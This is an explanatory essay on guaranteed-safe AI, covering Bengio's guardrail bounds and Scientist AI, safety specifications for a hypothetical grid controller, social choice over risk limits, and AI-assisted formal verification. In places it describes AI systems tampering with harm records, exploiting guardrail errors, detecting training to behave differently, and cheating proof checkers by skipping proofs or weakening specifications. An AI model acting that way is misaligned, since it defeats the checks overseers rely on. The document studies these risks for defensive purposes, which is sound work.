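The gatekeeper can use this result by keeping every theory that might plausibly be true. It ranks the theories by weight, then keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

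P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, D) among the theories kept

This holds from the first observation. For the water tank, an α of 0.2 keeps only the theory that the chemical breaks down, so the gatekeeper allows the chemical. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the residue theory, and lowering it to 0.005 also adds the lining theory. The gatekeeper refuses at both of these lower settings.

A weaker bound does not require this list. It equals the largest product of weight and harm, here 0.005, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With a δ of 0.05 and a prior weight of 1/3, the bound is 30%. With a prior weight of 1/100, it is 1,000%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

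Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory. In later work, Bengio prefers priors that shrink exponentially as a theory's description gets longer. If the weight halves with each extra bit, a theory 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, has a prior weight of roughly 8 × 10^−31. A 95% guarantee would then need an α below about 4 × 10^−32. A gatekeeper that kept such implausible theories would probably always find one that predicts disaster. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but with such a prior it may prevent the system from doing anything useful.

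### If the true theory is missing

Neither theorem's guarantee holds if the true theory has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a system that considers only two biased ones. Suppose the system believes that heads comes up either 70% or 30% of the time. Neither theory fits better in the long run, so the system swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other. If heads meant a burst pipe, the system would at times be almost sure that the risk was 30% when it was really 50%.

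The 2024 paper gives a partial answer for independent data. The weight concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. But a theory might describe a thousand ordinary days at the waterworks better than any other and still fail to predict a chemical reaction that hasn't happened yet.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader set of theories, which includes any causal model that someone could write, at any length, in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. They argue that every known scientific model would fit. The broader set is more likely to contain the true theory, but a long theory starts with a tiny weight, which brings back the problem of choosing α.

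### An exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests the gatekeepers on a game with ten levers. A row of ten zeros and ones describes each lever, and a hidden row of the same length determines the payouts. A lever's average payout is the number of places in which both rows have a one, and each actual payout varies randomly around that average. The player starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible hidden row, and updates the weights after each payout. The player usually prefers the levers it expects to pay most, but this conflicts with its safety, because the machine explodes and the game ends if any payout exceeds a threshold set at about what the best lever pays on average.

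Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each gatekeeper and tried several limits on the chance of an explosion. For comparison, they let one gatekeeper use the true hidden row. Its games had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many at 10% per turn. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion in about 93% of games. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per turn.

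The gatekeeper that averaged over theories had no explosions at low limits. At higher limits it had many, and it generally earned less than the cheating gatekeeper. The results for the gatekeeper that kept a list of theories depended heavily on α. With α near zero, it blocked almost every action, so the player rarely exploded and earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging. The simpler cautious rule, which assumes an independence that the game violates, was about as restrictive as the list-keeping gatekeeper with a very low α.

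In this game, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1/20,000. At values this small, the gatekeeper appears to block almost everything. At larger values, it overestimated the danger far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for safer levers. For levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, a gatekeeper with a large α usually underestimated the danger, so its good overall record hid failures on the actions that mattered most.

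### Approximation and records of harm

A computer can exactly update the weights of 1,024 theories, but not of every theory that might describe a city. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the theorems don't cover its errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a fuller design from Bengio's group, suggests using networks that generate theories in proportion to their weights. It reports that such methods have so far worked only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those behind leading AI models.

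Bengio mainly replies that the approximation improves reliably with more computation. In the meantime, designers can add a safety margin and have the system decline to answer when its estimate is uncertain. These are sensible precautions, but nobody knows how large the margin should be when training stops. For the water tank, an error of half a percentage point in one weight reversed the decision.

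An AI system that proposes actions might also learn to find cases where the estimate is wrong, a problem the 2024 paper leaves open. The 2025 proposal requires the gatekeeper, which it calls a guardrail, to be at least as capable as the system it checks and to use extra computation on each decision. This would make the errors harder to exploit, but the guardrail would have to keep pace with the most advanced AI.

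The system also needs to learn what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues don't require a written safety rule, but they require data about harm and leave producing it to future work. Suppose the water company uses customers' complaints as this data. The theories "the chemical makes people ill" and "the chemical causes recorded complaints" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the AI system deletes complaints, the wrong theory starts to fit the data better. With a small enough α, the gatekeeper very probably keeps both theories until the records first become inaccurate. If the correct theory counts tampering as a harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt at tampering.

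In the 2026 design, people describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the system considers several interpretations of the description. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that their definition needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis depend on it. But the guardrail won't block a harm that the definition leaves out.

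### A predictor without goals

The gatekeeper would be of little use if it had goals of its own, so Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions with probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

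A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that this distinction has much substance, since a network trained only to rate chess moves would become a chess player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs as moves. The critic is right about the complete system, because the design is meant to prevent hidden goals and can't stop people from adding goals openly. The proposal itself warns that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. It suggests that the guardrail screen those questions and answers too, and adds that laws and treaties are also necessary. But the chess objection doesn't defeat the narrower claim that an honest move-rater has no goal outside the game that would lead it to misrate a move.

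The 2026 version is designed to remove two sources of hidden goals. Ordinary language models learn by imitating people, so they may also pick up people's drives. Scientist AI would store most text as a record that somebody said something, and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "The chemical is safe" would enter the data as a statement by the chemical's manufacturer.

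The other source is feedback from the system's effects on the world. Imagine a system that publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the chance stays at 5%, but if it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the 99% forecast leaves less uncertainty, so it gets a slightly better score on average. Developers who reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore teach it to cause bank failures.

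Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of reward. Training may use only a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after release. That restriction is demanding for a company, since developers normally want to know how each version performs in use. If several forecasts would each come true if made, separate code picks one by a rule that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm.

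### The 2026 safety case

Even with these precautions, training produces an imperfect network, and some imperfect networks might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has screened them, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers at all. They group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

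P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The short proof also assumes that training can't reach any predictor that was impossible at the start. The theorem is useful only if C and R are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must underestimate the danger 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the mistakes could easily have a common cause. If 1% of predictors underestimate gradual psychological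 influence in general, then about 1% might make all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if making harmful errors barely changes the training error.

The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior, so it misses any hazard that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. A further assumption is that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. This needs checking because many small permitted risks can add up to a large one, as in the slot machine example.

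*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is reasonable as a claim about deception, because a predictor that lies is also inaccurate. But there is still a trade-off between caution and usefulness. The 2026 guardrail handles it differently from the 2024 rule, by comparing the average chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer. With averaging, the lining theory would make the water company's chemical look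 riskier, but it could no longer block the chemical by itself unless the designers set a strict threshold.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main result so far is the 2026 safety case, which contains no experiments. The paper states what converting text into attributed claims must achieve, but it doesn't supply a finished method.

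The paper does propose ways to test the argument. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and look for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also check whether a predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X" when the wording or language changes.

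LawZero's research page also describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers switch off parts of a network in the same way during training, so a model might be able to detect training and behave differently. The result adds to the case against relying on tests alone, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

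LawZero still describes Scientist AI as under development. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale, and Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million. The 2025 proposal includes a quicker option, fine-tuning an existing leading model as a guardrail. Bengio's group expects weaker safety assurances from this version because the underlying model would already have learned to imitate people.

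## Who can write down what safe means, and who decides?

Somebody has to describe the harm that Bengio's predictor should avoid, and a verifier needs a written safety specification before it can prove anything. People therefore have to define "safe" precisely and agree on how much risk to accept.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 on the same principle as their levels of world model. The table applies their levels to an AI system that controls a power grid. (The grid examples are invented.)

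| Level | What serves as the specification | Example for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Developers train the controller to cut costs |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Engineers watch simulations and rate the controller's decisions |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model judges whether the controller "keeps people safe" |
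| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | The grid's frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | No vulnerable household loses power, and a network identifies the vulnerable households |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI builds from parts people have audited | AI drafts hundreds of linked rules and engineers check each one |
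| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety as a whole | Experts define every way in which the grid could hurt someone |
| 7 | A complete account of what humans want in every context | The rules cover everything anyone might value, on the grid or elsewhere |

At the bottom of the scale, a verifier has no precise specification to check. Human judges may notice a harm that nobody thought to write down, but they can't examine every situation. At the top, somebody would have to settle what everyone wants, which Dalrymple designed his plan to avoid. Proponents therefore concentrate on the levels in between, where a specification is precise enough to verify but covers only some of what people value.

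Engineers already work at level 3 when they write formal rules for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with similar tasks, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

They also recommend writing rules for a whole system rather than for each part. Nobody can state formally which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but it is much easier to state that a car must not hit one. This approach doesn't help when the system's purpose is open-ended. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes.

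Level 4 avoids some of this work by letting a neural network learn what a word like "vulnerable" refers to. The value of the proof then depends on how accurately the network has learned this. If the network fails to recognise people who use breathing machines at home, a controller can provably protect every household the network recognises as vulnerable and still cut those people off.

### Rules that can be fully met

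Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely, because a system that has done so is no longer under pressure to optimise. For example, a thermostat that must keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees has nothing more to do at 19. But if developers reward a controller for every pound it saves, it is always under pressure to find another saving, however strange the method.

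A system with a bounded objective may still keep trying to get closer to the bound. For example, a probability can't exceed 1, but a controller that maximises the probability of success could use ever more resources to raise it from 0.9999 to 0.99999 and beyond. The specification therefore needs a threshold above which further improvement counts for nothing.

Even then, the controller usually has another goal, such as keeping costs low. It is no longer rewarded for exceeding the safety rule, only for meeting it as cheaply as possible. If the rule doesn't fully capture its purpose, the controller may be able to save money by meeting the rule without serving that purpose.

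### A controller that follows its rule

Suppose a grid's frequency, f, must stay close to 50 hertz. It falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. The operator gives an AI controller this rule:

P(49.8 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.2 for every moment t of the day) ≥ 0.9999

This allows about one bad day in 27 years. Suppose also that a large power station breaks down on one day in five and leaves the grid 500 megawatts short. (All these figures are invented.)

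The controller could respond by starting a reserve gas plant, which fails to start in time once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of a bad day would then be 1/5 × 1/1,000, or one in 5,000, twice what the rule allows. It could instead disconnect 500,000 homes using a kilowatt each. The switches fail only once in 100,000 attempts, so the chance of a bad day falls to one in 500,000. The verifier rejects the gas plant and accepts the power cuts. The proof is correct even though the controller would cut power to half a million homes about once every five days.

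The operator repairs the rule by adding a second condition: with probability at least 0.9999, no more than 1,000 homes may lose power against their owners' will on any day. The controller now has to keep two gas plants ready. If the plants fail independently, both will fail to start in time once in a million attempts, so this plan meets both conditions. Both conditions hold together with probability at least 0.9998, because their chances of failure add up to at most two in 10,000.

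The repaired rule still has gaps. The controller could save fuel by cutting off the same village of 1,000 homes every evening. It could raise the price of electricity so high that poor families turn off their own heating, which the rule allows because nobody loses power against their will. It could also empty the hydroelectric reservoirs by midnight, because the rule covers only one day at a time. The operator can forbid each of these only after somebody has thought of it. Programmers have found errors of this kind even in formally verified software.

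These gaps are examples of Goodhart's law, introduced by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. A measure that normally works well may stop working once somebody makes it a target. Frequency was a good measure of a healthy grid while human operators ran it, because they would not have disconnected a city to save fuel. Suppose 10,000 plans satisfy the frequency rule, and ten of them do so by cutting people off. A plan picked at random is fine 99.9% of the time. But cutting people off saves fuel, so a controller that minimizes fuel use will choose one of the ten. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

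### Defining harm directly

Instead of listing bad outcomes one by one, the operator could forbid harm itself. An appendix to the 2024 paper gives a possible definition. It assigns each outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome o such that

u(o) < d, and some other action would have led to an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o)

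Suppose a household has a utility of 1 with power and 0.4 during a power cut, and the default is 0.9. If the controller disconnects the household when it could have started a gas plant instead, the household gets 0.4, which is below both the default and the 1 it would have had with power. The controller has therefore harmed the household. This is the right answer, and reaching it doesn't require anyone to list power cuts as forbidden.

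The definition is less useful when there is a real shortage and some household has to lose power. Whichever household the controller cuts off would have been better off if the controller had cut off a neighbour instead. The controller therefore harms somebody whatever it does, so it can't satisfy a rule against all harm.

Dalrymple's programme compares the outcome with what would have happened had the AI system done nothing, and Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's thesis keeps that comparison as an example. This comparison handles the shortage better. If the whole grid would have collapsed without the controller, the controller has not harmed the disconnected household, which would have lost power anyway. But by the same reasoning, a controller does no harm if it cuts off the household while leaving a working gas plant idle.

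Setting the default also requires a value judgment. If it were set at 0.3 because power cuts are common in that region, no power cut would count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and accept that applying it in a complex world model would be very difficult.

Another approach is to use a conservative rule, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The operator might require enough spare plants to replace the three largest power stations at once. If the model of the grid is right, no shortage of the kind described above can happen, and the operator never has to define harm. But those plants burn fuel on many mild days when nobody needs them. A rule that guards against one danger can also allow another. For example, a rule against ever disconnecting anyone protects each household from the controller, but it could let the whole grid collapse in an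 emergency.

Developers might also try to learn the specification from what people do. Suppose past operators always kept hospitals connected. They may have wanted to protect patients, or just their largest customers. If every hospital in the records is also a large customer, more records of the same kind won't show which motive they had, and the difference will matter when a small clinic needs power. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data leave some ambiguity of this sort, even in infinite amounts.

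### Turning intentions into formal rules

Programmers face the same problem when they ask AI to write code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an "intent gap" between what a user asks for informally and what a program precisely does. Closing it means translating the request into a specification that a computer can check. The paper identifies the main bottleneck as confirming that the specification is right, which only the user can do.

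One remedy is to show users examples instead of formulas. An AI system that has drafted two readings of the grid rule could look for a case where they give different results, then ask the operator, "May the controller cut off the same village five evenings in a row?" The answer rules out one reading. *Intent Formalization* cites early research in which interactive tests like this made programs more accurate, and conditions written by AI caught real bugs that earlier methods had missed.

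Formal languages can mislead readers even when a rule is short. Linear temporal logic, which engineers use to describe how a system may behave over time, includes the operators "always" and "eventually". A translator might turn "customers who lose power get it back" into

always (disconnected → eventually reconnected)

This looks right, but "eventually" has no deadline, so a controller that reconnects people after ten years satisfies it. To address this, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a language model to explain which part of the formula represents which part of the request. It also discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline, which might make a missing deadline easier to see.

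A wrong translation is dangerous because the later steps still work. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, warns that a silent mistranslation turns a solver's certificate into "confident nonsense". If "nobody goes without power for more than an hour a day" becomes "no power cut lasts more than an hour", a household could have ten 50-minute cuts in one day and the certificate would still be valid.

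Some evidence suggests that people find AI-written specifications as good as expert-written ones. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes specifications for existing programs, participants reviewed 70 pairs of code and specification without knowing where each specification came from. They rated SpecSyn's about as highly as the reference versions, with no statistically significant difference. But the participants had learned the verification tool in a course, the study covered only 14 functions, and a high rating doesn't prove that a specification is correct. The result is encouraging for small pieces of software, but it doesn't show whether a hospital manager could find the gap in a grid rule.

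The field has not settled on what a specification for AI systems in general should look like. *The Missing Layer* (2026) divides the oversight of AI into six areas, including security, governance and accountability. Two of these areas have competing, incompatible ways of writing specifications, and the other four have no widely used method.

### Who sets the acceptable risk?

With a perfect definition of a blackout, the operator would still have to decide whether to accept one every 27 years. More reliability costs money, and people differ in how much they would pay and how badly a blackout would hurt them.

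AI companies currently make most of these choices themselves. Their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a dangerous ability triggers stronger precautions, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the companies chose these thresholds ad hoc, with little justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero for how its developer chose a risk tolerance, because there was no evidence that the developer had asked the public what risk was acceptable.

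Setting a threshold for each danger also leaves open how much total risk is acceptable. If ten independent dangers each have a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' frameworks often don't state a rule for accepting the combined risk.

In October 2024 Dalrymple's call for proposals asked researchers to develop better ways of making these decisions, including ways to find out what risk curve a society wants. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use such curves to limit how often accidents with a given number of deaths may happen. For example, a society might accept an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 people only once in a million years. The smaller accidents would then cause an average of one death per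 century, and the larger ones an average of one per thousand years. This society would be ten times stricter about deaths in the larger accidents, and engineering calculations cannot determine whether that is right.

Most people have no ready opinion about a one in 100,000 risk, so Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, expect that the public will need to deliberate before voting, perhaps in councils with expert advice. Regulators or campaign groups with technical knowledge could also represent people. The researchers add that decisions about whose preferences count for more should also be democratic, since whoever chooses the weights can largely choose the result.

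Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, describe software for drawing out people's preferences. It would ask each person which features of a decision matter to them and suggest a way to measure each one, such as a standard index of inequality for fairness. The person would then use sliders to weight the features and see how the ranking of the options changes. This makes trade-offs easier to see, but the suggested measures are proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

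### Three groups, three ways to decide

Suppose three groups must agree on a limit for the yearly chance that the controller causes a regional blackout. Factories accept one in 10,000, households one in 100,000 and hospitals one in 10 million. A stricter limit raises everyone's bills, so each group's figure is the balance it prefers between blackout risk and cost.

If the groups vote and take the median, the limit is one in 100,000. Bachmann and colleagues recommend procedures based on medians because they reduce the influence of extreme and strategic votes. For example, the median would not change if the hospitals demanded one in a trillion. However, with this limit the hospitals face a risk 100 times higher than the one they accept.

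If every group can veto any risk above the highest it accepts, the limit is one in 10 million. Nobody faces a risk they rejected, but one group can set the standard for everybody, and there may be no controller that meets it.

Bargaining rules look for a compromise, but they need more information. Turan and colleagues favour Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over a fallback. Write the limit as 10^−x, so that the groups' favourite values of x are 4, 5 and 7. Assume that each group's utility is

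−(x − favourite)²

A limit ten times too high or too low then costs a group one point, and a limit 100 times too high or too low costs it four. For the fallback, Turan and colleagues use a "random dictator", which means drawing one group by lot and letting it choose. On average, this would give the factories −10/3, the households −5/3 and the hospitals −13/3. The rule therefore looks for the x that maximises

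(10/3 − (x − 4)²) × (5/3 − (x − 5)²) × (13/3 − (x − 7)²)

while leaving no group worse off than the fallback. The answer is x = 16/3, or a limit of about one in 215,000, and every group gains the same amount, 14/9.

| Rule | Limit | Limit if hospitals demand one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Veto | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a trillion |
| Nash bargaining | about 1 in 215,000 | 1 in 10 million |

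Under these assumptions, the hospitals can exaggerate to get exactly the limit they really want from Nash bargaining. The result also depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose there will be no controller without a deal. The factories would find this as bad as a limit 10,000 times too strict, and the households as bad as one 1,000 times too strict. The hospitals, which have their own generators, would find it only as bad as a limit ten times too high. The bargain then moves to about one in 3.8 million, because the hospitals have the least to lose if the talks fail. Somebody has to choose the utilities and the fallback, and those choices can matter more than the bargaining rule, even though the rule may look neutral.

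Even when every option is vetoed by someone, a mixture of the options may be acceptable to everyone. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example with three options and three people, in which no single option meets everyone's minimum standard. Using the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time meets all three people's standards on average. The paper's method finds such a mixture by asking only whether each person would accept a proposal. If no mixture works, the method establishes that, so the designers know to look for better options rather than negotiate further.

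Mixing wouldn't help the three groups on the grid, because they all care about the same risk and the hospitals' limit would still apply to the average. Mixing also depends on people judging a mixture by its average, and someone who thinks an action is wrong may object even if it is taken only a quarter of the time.

### Giving minorities a limited veto

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for a voting rule between a full veto, which gives even the smallest group complete control, and a majority vote, which gives a minority no control. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rule then returns every option that society should consent to, which may be all of them or none.

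The basic minority rule lets a group veto a share of the options in proportion to its size. If 25 out of 100 people agree on which of ten possible controllers are worst, and find those unacceptable, they can block the bottom two, whatever the other 75 want. But the rule requires no minimum level of support, so it may approve an option that hardly anyone likes if its opponents don't agree enough about the other options.

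Dong and colleagues therefore propose a version that strengthens a group's veto when an option has few supporters. The 25 people can now block their bottom three controllers even if all the others approve of them. If only 50 people approve of the fourth-worst, they can block that too. In general, a group of s people out of n can always block a share of the options equal to

s / (n − s)

This is about 11% for 10% of the voters, close to their share of the population. It rises to 67% for 40% and 100% for half, so an option needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass.

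Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, including political elections, priorities for kidney transplants and people's ratings of AI answers to ethical questions. The basic minority rule let through an option with less than half the voters' approval in 52 of the 319 cases about AI answers and in all 60 kidney cases. Simple majority approval let through options that a minority was entitled to block in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases. The combined rule did neither. It is a promising way to share out vetoes, but they assume that voters are honest, and the hospitals' exaggeration shows why that matters.

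The work comes from a project led by Markus Brill, whose team is one of six in Dalrymple's programme studying how to connect its technology to society. ARIA set aside £3.4m for this research. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on writing specifications through public deliberation, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are working on better formal models of society. The other three teams study AI systems that follow the law, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and ways to verify a system without revealing private information.

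### Can the public oversee a formal rule?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier. If a company trains a controller on its engineers' private ratings, outsiders can't tell what it has learned to sacrifice. If the company publishes a rule that allows 1,000 homes to lose power every day, the residents of a village with 1,000 homes can object before anyone switches the controller on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) makes a similar point about combining preferences. Common training methods rely on the implicit assumption that people share an underlying intuition, which developers can recover by asking enough people. Stating the voting rule makes such assumptions visible, so people can dispute them.

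The villagers would first have to understand the rule. Few people can read temporal logic, and a specification for a whole grid might run to thousands of lines. Publishing it could even strengthen the position of the experts who wrote it, because they could say they had consulted the public on a document that hardly anyone understood.

This objection is serious but not decisive. Few people read building regulations either, yet tenants benefit when independent engineers can read them and explain what they allow. The same could work for AI if opponents of a system have their own experts, and if software can turn formulas into examples that anyone can judge. It would work best at levels 3, 5 and 6, where people can read every part of the specification, and much less well at level 4, where the definition of "vulnerable" is inside a neural network and nobody can read it.

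People can also check oversight by its results. Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as a voting rule and testing how often a group gets a worse outcome because it stated its preferences. A village could use such a test without reading the controller's rules.

Some values may never fit into a formal rule. A family might find it degrading to have to prove that a child is ill before the controller will keep their heating on. The operator could ban that demand, but not everything that people might find degrading. Judges can decide what words like "reasonable" mean case by case, but a verifier needs the meaning in advance. People's values also change as they discuss them, so any specification will need a procedure for amending it, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts.

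A grid operator can leave the hardest decisions to a person, such as which streets lose power when some must. People can then question that person's judgement, but this works only if such cases are rare and there is time to decide. An AI system that advises millions of people on their health or their marriages would face such cases constantly.

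## How much software can now be proved correct?

Engineers can often specify exactly what a piece of software must do, whereas nobody can do this for advice about a marriage. The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the work of finding proofs. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI expect AI to take over most of that work, and results from 2025 and 2026 show how much it has taken over so far.

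### Half a day for every line

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. In 2009 its developers finished proving it correct. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code in the language C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, has a lower ratio, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) still puts its proofs at eight times the length of the compiler itself.

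The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code never does anything its written specification forbids. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later proofs covered the compiled code on some processors and showed that one program can't read or change another's data without permission. They don't rule out timing leaks, in which a program works out a secret from how long the computer takes to do something.

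In the DARPA-funded HACMS programme, contractors put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. They verified only some of the software on board. They used seL4 to separate the flight controls from less important software, and wrote critical parts of the flight software in languages that rule out many memory errors. In 2015 the organisers gave professional attackers control of the helicopter's camera software, but the attackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

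Nobody had proved that the camera software was secure, so the test began by assuming that an attacker had already taken it over. The proof also did not guarantee that the helicopter would stay in the air, and it did not cover a jammed radio link or a false satellite-navigation signal. But a verified kernel of a few thousand lines had protected the flight controls from a much larger body of unverified code. Dalrymple wants gatekeepers to do the same job for AI.

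### How a model and a proof checker work together

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best things to have language models write, because an invented step only costs another attempt.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do "vericoding", which means writing both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. Each task gives the model a specification with gaps for the program and proof. One task asks for a program that adds two binary numbers written with the lowest digit first. The answer must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the inputs.

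Suppose the model's first program forgets the final carry, so that 1 + 1 comes out as 0. (The attempts in this example are invented.) The checker rejects the program, and a script passes the error message back to the model. The second program writes the carry and always gives the right answer, but the checker rejects it too, because the model hasn't shown that the loop works for numbers of every length. To do so, the model needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true each time the program processes another digit. Here, after i digits,

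(value of the digits written so far) + carry × 2^i = (value of the first i digits of one input) + (value of the first i digits of the other)

The model adds this line on its third attempt, and the checker accepts the result. Bursuc and colleagues found that models generally had this kind of trouble, writing programs easily but struggling with the proofs. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and ten at the hardest group, which included the binary addition.

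The loop also needs protection against cheating. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, has a command that leaves a proof unfinished, and a model could use it to skip the difficult part. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks. They also thought a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

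### What the benchmark measured

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models from 2025 on them without any special training. They counted a task as solved if any of the models solved it, so their headline rates are higher than any single model's.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus proof tool | 31% | 44% |
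| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny automates much of the proof. In Rust, a proof must also show that no result is too large to store, the problem that affects Java's absolute-value function. Bursuc and colleagues think models did worst in Lean because most of their Lean training had been on mathematics rather than programs.

Models did much better when the program already existed and they only had to add the hints that Dafny needs to verify it, a task that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes as annotation completion. On a set of 782 such programs, success rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% a little over a year later, but the first figure is for one model and the second combines several. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, so the single-model failure rate still fell by about two-thirds.

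When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the benchmark's successful solutions by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but the programs didn't necessarily do what the original problem asked. Most tasks also needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and models failed more often on longer solutions. The results were therefore encouraging for single functions but weak evidence about anything the size of an operating system.

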